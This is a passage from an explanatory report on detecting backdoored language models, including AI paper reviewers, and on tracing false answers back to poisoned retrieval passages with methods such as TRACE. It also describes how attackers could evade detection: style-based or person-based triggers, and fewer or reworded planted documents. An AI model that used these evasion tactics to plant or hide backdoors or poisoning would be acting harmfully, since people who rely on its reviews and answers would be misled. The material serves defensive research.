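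The successful search had two advantages that a real defender would lack. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list of candidates themselves, and they inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The result therefore shows only that a defender can recognise the right trigger after trying it. Trying 24,000 single words on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million model responses, and trying every pair of those words on the same prompts would take about 86 billion.

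Searching an AI reviewer for triggers would be harder still. If each test prompt were a full paper of 10,000 tokens, testing single words alone would require the model to process 36 billion tokens. The trigger that worked best in the reviewing experiment by Li and colleagues was a whole sentence, which a list of single words would not contain. AI reviewers also raise their scores for many harmless changes in wording, so the search would probably flag sentences that are not planted triggers.

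Some backdoor triggers have no fixed wording. Hughes and colleagues also planted backdoors triggered by a style of writing or by any mention of a certain person. An attacker who expected a word search could choose such a trigger.

A defender may still notice that something is wrong without finding the trigger. Many of the backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak, and some had unusual scores on a test of truthfulness. Recognizing an unusual score requires a baseline from a similar clean model, which the researchers had but the defender in their scenario does not. The training data was also heavily poisoned, usually at 10%, and a weaker backdoor might leave fainter signs. Hughes and colleagues, who did not test any AI reviewers, conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor.

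A conference could instead try to remove triggers without detecting them first, by having another model paraphrase each manuscript before the AI reviewer reads it. This might work against a backdoor triggered by exact words, but not one triggered by the paper's subject. Paraphrasing could also introduce errors, and nobody appears to have tested the method on a backdoored reviewer.

### From a false answer back to its source

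When a false statement turns up in a report or a review, an investigator can try to find the document that caused it if the system saved the passages it retrieved. The investigator removes one passage at a time and runs the model again. If the false statement disappears only when a particular passage is missing, that passage is probably the source. Because a model's output varies between runs, each test may need several repetitions.

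This method fails if two passages contain the same false claim, because removing either one leaves the other. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes TRACE, a method that uses such repetition. It looks for words that recur in the retrieved passages and strongly influence the model's answer, then checks how they affect what the model predicts. An unusual focus on the same answer in several passages suggests that somebody planted them. TRACE does not need a second model or examples of known attacks.

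TRACE and the removal of single passages each work best where the other fails. If an attacker plants only one document, nothing recurs, and TRACE's stated scope excludes that case. TRACE may also miss planted documents that express the same claim in different words. An attacker who knew about TRACE could use fewer documents or vary their wording, though using fewer would also make the attack less likely to succeed.

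The developers recommend TRACE for a first screening, not for blocking answers automatically, because false alerts would outnumber true ones wherever attacks are rare. False alerts are less of a problem after an incident, when the investigator already knows that the answer is false. But repetition alone does not prove an attack, since honest papers may repeat the same mistake because they all cite the same source.

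If the model still makes the false statement with live search turned off, it probably learned it in training. Removing the suspected documents and retraining the model would be the clearest test, but few people could afford it for a large model. Searching the training corpus for the claim is cheaper, if the developer has kept the corpus and allows access. The search would be easy for an invented word such as "bixonimania", but a false claim about smoking and lung cancer shares its vocabulary with thousands of legitimate documents, which the investigator would have to read to find the planted ones.
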